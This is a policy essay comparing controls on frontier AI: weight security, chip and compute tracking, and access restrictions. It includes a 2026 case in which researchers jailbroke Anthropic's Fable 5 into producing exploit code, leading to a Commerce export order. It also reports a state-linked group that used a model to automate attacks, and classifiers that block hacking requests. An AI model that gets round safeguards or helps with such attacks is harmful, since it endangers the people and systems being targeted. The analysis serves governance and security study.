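The levels summarise expert opinion, not test results. The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Their views on the strongest attackers ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said the lists of measures were not a complete standard, and judged that in 2024 nobody could yet achieve SL5. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements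 for AI data centres.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what they would need against a state such as China.

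Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. In a risk report published in August, it said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer met the necessary standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly estimates that the industry is at roughly SL3.

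These estimates agree closely enough to suggest that the leading companies can probably keep out most criminals but cannot count on keeping out a determined government.

Improving security will take years. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. SL5 would take at least five years, until 2031 at the earliest, and would need active help from national security agencies. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. But a company that sells security services has little reason to exaggerate how long its customers will wait for results.

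Gekker and colleagues also explain why companies are likely to underinvest in security. Each additional layer of protection costs more than the last, while more of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company. A developer loses money if a competitor steals its model, so it will pay for protection against industrial spies. If a foreign government steals the same model and uses it for cyberattacks, other people bear much of the damage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, therefore calls for a national effort to reach the top security level.

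### An export licence for weights

The United States adopted a legal control on weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also created export category 4E091 for the weights of the most powerful closed models.

A model fell into the category if its developer had trained it with 10^26 or more computational operations. The count included fine-tuning and other later training but not data collection and preparation. The bureau used training compute as a stand-in for ability because developers set a compute budget at the start and models trained with more compute generally perform better. It chose 10^26 because companies around the world already held the weights of models trained with less compute, so controlling those would have had little effect.

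Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination. For most destinations the bureau would apply a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. The bureau reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model could do, and that further spread would be difficult to stop because weights are easy to copy.

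Companies headquartered in any of eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. These companies could also store the weights in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule placed no new restriction on using a model through an API, so customers in countries that could not receive the weights could still send requests to the model.

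The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States if a foreign developer had trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American export law. Nuclear cooperation agreements extend a supplier's control abroad in much the same way and have the same weakness, because the supplier loses legal control over a country that can build its own equipment.

The rule was also limited because it governed where weights went rather than how well developers guarded them at home. A company could keep its best model in a poorly defended American data centre without a licence. The security conditions applied to foreign recipients, although the most valuable copies were mostly in the United States.

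No developer ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and offended countries outside the favoured group. Nuclear suppliers had heard the second complaint in the 1970s. The department did not give up export controls on AI models altogether, and in June 2026 it used a licence order to restrict access to two finished models.

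### The European commitment

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses the protection of weights rather than their movement. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitments apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

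Under Commitment 6, a signatory must protect its model and the physical infrastructure around it throughout the model's lifecycle, including while the model is in training or used only inside the company. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders and the company's own insiders, which makes the minimum roughly comparable to SL3. The Code lists measures for meeting the goal, such as a register of the places that hold the weights, but a company can substitute others that achieve the same purpose.

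The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already public.

### Why published weights end both controls

The American rule similarly exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. Officials would set a moving threshold for the second exemption by estimating how many operations it took to train a model as capable as the best open one. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If the estimate were 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence, even though it was above the original threshold.

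A government or criminal group that can download a better model has no reason to steal a worse one, so guarding the worse one costs money and protects nobody. RAND likewise says that individual copies of a model are not worth securing once the model is public. Plutonium is different because it is a physical material in limited supply. A state that has 8 kg may still want another 8 kg, and each country's stock needs guarding however much other countries hold.

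The bureau also had reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be less capable than the best closed ones. Open weights helped small companies and researchers studying model safety. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", which left room for a later rule.

These exemptions are sensible, but they limit what a control on weights can achieve. The control protects only the lead that closed models have over open ones, and any capable developer in any country can shorten that lead by publishing its weights. If the American rule had still been in force when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the release would have exempted every less capable American closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues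 that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls have to work at other chokepoints.

The comparison with the best open model can also miss dangerous closed models. The American rule measured ability by combining widely used benchmarks, so it would not have controlled a closed model that scored lower overall but was better at one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software or advising on biology. A thief who wanted a model for that task would have good reason to prefer the closed one.

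A developer can also end its security duties by publishing the weights, because Commitment 6 requires a company to guard them against theft only until it chooses to publish them. The nuclear equivalent would be releasing a plant from its security obligations because it had handed out its plutonium. Rules on storage cannot settle whether a developer should publish. RAND treats that as a separate decision, which should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

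### Who should enforce security

Most security duties in force today come from the companies themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the published frameworks of 12 developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and lists model weight security as a shared feature. In a typical framework, the company names an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous and promises stronger security if its tests find that ability. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection from around SL2 to around SL4, with the highest level for systems that could do AI research with almost no human help.

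The main objection to controlling weights in this way is that the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, picks the security measures and judges whether they are adequate, whereas IAEA inspectors judge a nuclear plant's records for themselves. If the developer falls short, it can revise the framework. Google DeepMind presented its levels as recommendations, and Anthropic could place the attackers hardest to stop outside the scope of its safeguards because it defined that scope itself. The European Code is firmer, but companies choose whether to sign it and set their own security goals. Even the American rule would have let exporters decide for themselves whether a model was exempt, although they could have asked the government for a ruling.

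A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four ways of enforcing security. It draws on seven existing American systems for enforcing security standards on companies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

The study's strictest option is a law passed by Congress, under which a new institute in the Commerce Department would set standards for all high-risk developers, inspect their sites in person and test their defences. The institute could impose penalties or suspend a company's operations. The study rates this option highest for security and likely compliance, and as the only one of the four with a strong prospect of stopping hostile states. It would also put the heaviest burden on industry.

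A second possibility is to use the government's buying power. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to pass an outside audit, and could lose their authorisation if their standards slipped. This would cost the industry less, but companies could avoid the audit by not selling to the government, and more might do so if the requirements were too strict.

Alternatively, developers could form a consortium that certifies its own members. It would know the technology well and could publicly expel members that broke the rules. However, it would have an incentive to keep its standards low to attract members. The last option leaves companies to regulate themselves while the government shares intelligence, helps write standards and offers security testing. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the least security and very uneven results, though it would impose no new burden.

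They leave the choice open, saying it depends on how dangerous AI may become and whether market incentives are strong enough to deal with the danger. The record since 2024 gives some evidence on the second question. RAND published its security levels that year, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to protect their models, but by the end of 2026 the two best-known developers were still at about SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

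Supporters of controlling weights can reply that the objection concerns who enforces the duties, not whether weights are the right thing to guard. Legislators could make the existing standards binding. The EU's AI Act already does this in part by requiring adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. It allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

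The reply is strongest on standards and weakest on verification. RAND's levels let outsiders estimate how far a company falls short, which they could not do before 2024. But when assessors reached a conclusion Anthropic didn't like, it could answer that they had not seen its systems. Of the four options, only the law passed by Congress would send government inspectors to check a company's systems.

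## The case for controlling the chips and the training run

Government inspectors might improve a developer's security, but they would still be protecting a file that a thief has to copy only once. Some researchers therefore think that controls on weights come too late and governments should act while a model still depends on physical equipment. Nuclear inspectors work mostly with materials and plants, which they can weigh or locate. The closest equivalents in AI are training chips and the data centres that hold them.

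### Uranium and computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare computing power, or compute, with uranium. Mining companies turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, much as factories turn raw materials into chips. Other plants then enrich the yellowcake to a low or high level, much as developers use chips to train a model with more or less ability. They think similar considerations apply to plutonium.

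The comparison is inexact because training processes data, not chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore also compare a single chip with a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre with an enrichment plant. By the same logic, a data centre could be compared with a reprocessing plant and the finished weights with separated plutonium.

Inspectors pay close attention to enrichment capacity because it largely determines breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A regulator could do a similar calculation with chips. Sastry and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American rule on weights, in 39 days. An organisation with 1,000 would need almost eleven years. Anyone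 who knows how many chips an organisation has can therefore rule out some training runs without seeing any code.

Training compute is weaker evidence of purpose than uranium enrichment is. A state has few innocent reasons to enrich uranium far beyond what power reactors need, but a model trained with a lot of compute can have thousands of harmless uses.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make the chips.

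Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, often in a complex that covers several football fields and draws more than 100 megawatts. By one estimate, only around 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, if necessary by unplugging it. A hacker who breaks into a data centre can use its chips only until the owner notices, whereas a hacker who copies a model's weights keeps them. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs.

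The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips is unusually narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, produces the machines TSMC needs to print extremely fine circuits. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on every property they considered, but rated trained models high only on concentration. They judged models to be moderately excludable and hard to detect or quantify.

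Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies. A regulator could therefore check what these developers report about a training run against their cloud providers' billing records. No such outside record exists for the security of stored weights. The billing check would work less well for Google, which trains leading models largely on its own chips.

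Rapid growth in computing capacity makes the concentration less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts that growth at 2.6-fold in a year. If the five companies keep their 71 percent while the total grows at that rate, everyone else will own three-quarters as much compute after one year as the whole world owned at the start. A regulator that watched only those five companies would leave a growing amount of compute unwatched, even though their share had not fallen.

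### The gap after training

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI as well, but they doubt that this can prevent the most severe harms. Running a single copy of a model takes relatively little compute, so nobody can find every computer that is running one. Some harms also spread beyond the place where someone used the model. If a model helps design a pathogen, the design can travel anywhere. A developer may also face serious risks even when it deploys a model only internally.

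This resembles Wohlstetter's argument about plutonium and time, and it favours controlling training, which takes effect before there are any weights to steal.

However, Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because a state also needs the uranium or plutonium. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and needs only moderate expertise in machine learning. They cite researchers who removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and one GPU. Controls on large data centres would not detect a job that small.

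The concession is a good reason to act before the weights exist, but it also shows that chip controls can do little afterwards. An enrichment plant has to keep running to produce material for more bombs, so inspectors who control the plant continue to limit the supply. A training run has to succeed only once, and after that a shortage of chips limits how many copies of the model someone can run, and how fast, but does not prevent them from getting the model.

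### Tracking chips and guarding weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tries to close this gap by combining chip controls with security for weights. It calls for governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", which means knowing where each chip is.

Under the proposal, a company that sells high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with good records could earn exemptions but would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would record activity between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips rather than resold them.

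Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating AI chips' firmware, the basic software that runs closest to the hardware, so that a chip reports its approximate location and stops working in an unauthorised country. A chip might also need its digital licence renewed regularly. They present these features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and do not expect perfect security.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower security goal for weights than RAND's highest level. They want companies to be able to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying to do so could take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rival powers will have capable AI and want to deny it to terrorists and small pariah states.

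Keeping powerful models from terrorist groups is more achievable than stopping all proliferation, but chip controls matter less for it than the comparison with uranium suggests. Few terrorist groups could pay for a leading training run even if they could buy the chips freely. For now, they are much more likely to get a powerful model by stealing or downloading one. Chip tracking will matter more against them if training becomes cheap, but by then they will need fewer chips.

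### What hardware can verify

Many of these proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated how close each was to use as of April 2026. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the published literature and do not cover secret work.

| Readiness | Examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls | Billing records miss privately run chips, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
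| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, location checks by software | Customers can split their work among several providers |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote shut-off | No working prototypes secure enough for the purpose |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically | No prototype, and no agreed way to choose the parties |

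The location check is among the more promising chip controls. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A domestic regulator could manage with existing tools because it can require companies to open their records. A treaty between rivals would need much stronger evidence, and the tools best suited to providing it are mostly the least developed. For example, current chips can produce a cryptographic report on what a single processor is running, but Ansari found that this did not yet work across the many processors of a large training run.

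Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such tools and another four years to spread them widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can impose new features on everyone because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but that concentration may last only until about 2032, or until 2036 on a more optimistic view.

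China has been trying to build its own chip supply chain, and restrictions on chip sales give it more reason to do so. Foreign customers for American enriched uranium reacted the same way in the 1970s. China is still behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

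Ansari does not think the hardware has to be impossible to defeat. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be too expensive. Tampering would only need to leave traces that an inspector could find later, which is the standard the IAEA works to.

The political problem may be harder. Remote shut-off would give the countries that control chip production, above all the United States, power over computers in other countries. The IAEA works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors. Governments that resented American consent rights over their spent fuel would have even more reason to resist remote shut-off.

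### Falling compute requirements

Chip controls work best while dangerous models need very large training runs. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, but estimates of the pace differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put the annual reduction at roughly a factor of three or four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, based on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of about 60, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. That figure is an average that depends on the author's subjective view of how much each level should count.

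The organisation with 1,000 H100 chips would need almost eleven years today for a training run of 10^26 operations. If the computing needed for the same ability fell threefold each year, training would take less than five months after three years. If it fell 60-fold each year, training would take about two months after one year.

Small organisations may not benefit from all of these improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales, so an organisation with few chips would gain less than average. This is a serious objection to the highest estimates, but the evidence is partly extrapolated and stops in 2023.

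Supporters can also reply that the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so organisations with the most chips should stay ahead. That helps a government whose main concern is who has the best model, but not one worried about a fixed ability, such as expert knowledge of how to make a pathogen, because that ability gets cheaper every year whatever the leaders do.

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls may only delay the spread of an ability, and say governments should use the delay to prepare defences. To keep covering the same ability, regulators would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, which would gradually extend the rules to universities and small companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that control through compute would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically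 dangerous model.

### Chips that emit no radiation

Border guards can use radiation detectors to look for uranium and plutonium, and inspectors can learn much about a sample from its radiation. Chips have no such signature, so smuggled ones are hard to tell from other electronic freight. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese compute, so even some of the best public figures are incomplete.

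The public record casts some doubt on the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. By September 2026, Epoch AI had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest may be in ordinary data centres that the group had not yet studied, and a government with customs records and legal powers should find more. But it would have to look well beyond the famous developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

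The largest data centres are becoming easier to spot. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers can also spread training across several sites. However, Ansari reports that start-ups had done this over ordinary internet connections only for models of up to 10 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 280 times as many.

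Detection is therefore fairly promising for the training runs that produce leading models but poor for small runs. As compute requirements fall, dangerous abilities that once required a large run can come from a small one. A chip registry would help with smaller clusters if it covered nearly every chip, but it would start with newly sold chips. Inspectors would still have to find the millions of chips that companies have already bought, which emit nothing detectable.

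## The case for controlling access to a finished model

Chip registries and guarded servers do not restrict what customers may do with a model once a developer offers it to them. The case for access controls rests on the fact that people do harm with a model by using it. On this view, a government should regulate who may use a finished model and for what purposes, and can mostly leave training alone.

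Access controls suit closed-weight models because the provider handles every request and can close an account, which ends the customer's access the same day. The customer keeps any answers already received, so withdrawing access limits future harm but cannot undo a dangerous answer.

### Different access for different users

Developers have restricted access to models since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, treats current practice as a continuation of that policy.

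The restrictions became much tighter in April 2026. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations a head start on repairing their software. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Defenders and attackers want the same ability, so a developer has to choose its users if it wants to help one group without helping the other.

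In June 2026 Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of Fable's main safeguards, a set of classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like harmful hacking. The company set them to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous. As a result, programmers with honest tasks had more of their requests refused.

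### The order of 12 June and its reversal

Anthropic released both versions on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

After the government learned of the Amazon report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access to either version. News Times (2026), citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

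Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it responded to the restriction on foreigners by switching off both versions for everyone, including Americans. A provider can enforce a rule about who may use a model only as precisely as it can identify its users. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

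*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said it was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can repeat such a test, whereas Commerce did not publish the evidence behind its order.

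Commerce loosened the restrictions in steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but officials could know who would use it, whereas anyone might use Fable 5.

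Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. By the next day the public could use Fable 5 again, and a group of approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

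### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The Biden administration's short-lived rule controlled the export of model weights, under category 4E091, but left customers free to use a model through an API. The June order required an export licence for API access itself. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this requirement as new. It says the same of Commerce's claim to control a model as a whole, rather than its weights or source code.

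Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

The letter cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
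- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave this second risk as the reason for the order. The fear is plausible for a model that is good at hacking. But the regulation concerns particular countries and uses, while the order applied to all foreigners, whatever they used the model for.

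Four members of Congress also questioned the first ground. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

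A more basic question is whether someone who types a request and reads the reply has received the technology at all. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that nothing is released to Fable's users in this sense, because they never see its weights, architecture or source code. The bureau said in a 2016 rule that being able to access a technology does not count as a release if the technology is not revealed.

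Other precedents support the same view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access. The bill's supporters presumably thought the bureau lacked that authority.

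Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. A foreign laboratory that asks a model enough questions and trains its own model on the answers acquires some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

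Rozenshtein suggests another possible basis. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be a controlled export. This is a better argument for restricting certain answers than for cutting off every foreign user. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

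The critics have the stronger case under the existing regulations, though Congress could change the law. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling has been reported, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

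### Voluntary testing and licensing in practice

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Under the framework, as the law firm Freshfields describes it, a developer would consult the government on whether an unfinished model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer would give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before letting trusted partners use it, and would choose those partners with officials.

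According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release. The executive order added a classified threshold based on hacking ability and gave officials a say in who would receive a model next.

A leaked draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review. Even 30 days is long by the industry's standards. R&D World cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading laboratory's releases in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, so a review lasting the full 30 days would take up about three-fifths of that gap.

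The executive order included an explicit statement that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the shorter review and the voluntary framework while others pushed to make it mandatory. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement.

OpenAI soon had to change its plans too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and it had told the government which partners were taking part. The administration cleared a broad release in July.

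*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's August analysis for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the company could release it to everyone. The centre is close to the Democratic Party, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

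The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) again called the framework a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to its terms or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes the situation of the largest American developers. They may be legally free to decline, but they have seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's product off the market overnight. Just Security published the counterargument that courts would quickly block a compulsory system with no basis in statute. That offers developers limited reassurance, because Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks without a court ruling.

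### Access controls and promises of peaceful use

Before they restricted reprocessing, nuclear suppliers relied on promises about how their exports would be used. India's 1974 nuclear explosion discredited such promises, and suppliers then tried to limit who could separate plutonium. By that precedent, controlling how customers use AI looks like a return to the policy that failed.

The precedent is less damaging than it first seems, because India kept its plutonium and an API customer has no copy of the model to put to another use. The provider can also monitor requests, so it doesn't have to rely on the customer's word. An API customer is more like a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, the position Ford and Carter wanted more countries to accept.

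Monitoring still misses some misuse. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. If a well-organised group can pass as an ordinary customer long enough to do damage, closing its account won't protect the first victims.

Dependence on a foreign supplier also creates political problems, because customers who doubt their supplier start building their own capacity, as happened with enriched uranium in the 1970s. RUSI warns that the June order encourages the same reaction, because allied countries saw that they could lose a leading model overnight. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers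 who run an open-weight model on their own machines no longer depend on American permission, so heavy use of access controls can reduce the number of people they cover.

### Where access controls stop working

Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can use the model without an account, so access controls are only as good as the developer's security against theft. They also do little about models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

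Published weights are a bigger problem because nobody has to steal them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the American framework leaves out open models and depends on voluntary cooperation, which is not expected from laboratories in rival countries. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

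The value of controlling access depends on what the best closed models can do that open ones cannot. RUSI finds that some open models are approaching the leaders on tests of hacking ability, although closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult work on exploiting flaws. Restricting access to that remaining ability can give defenders useful time. For tasks that an open model does just as well, the restriction burdens honest customers, and attackers can download the open model instead. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order of 12 June responded to something that foreigners could already get from a Chinese company.

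Lower prices give honest customers another reason to switch to open models. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million output tokens for its open model V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, a customer who also had to pass identity checks and wait for approval would need a strong reason to stay with the closed model.

### Who decides who gets access

Anyone who controls access can favour one user over another, so secrecy is more troubling here than in, say, a security standard for data centres. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, criticises the June order because it followed a tip from another company rather than a systematic comparison of models. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, yet it stayed on sale. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain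 risk, so many observers suspected the government was punishing it.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. There is no evidence that any administration has done this, but under an unpublished framework the public might never find out.

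Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions in a hacking test could train its model to score just below the threshold. This does not justify hiding who makes the decision, what standard they apply or how a company can appeal. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published articles when regulators may demand information and evaluate a model.

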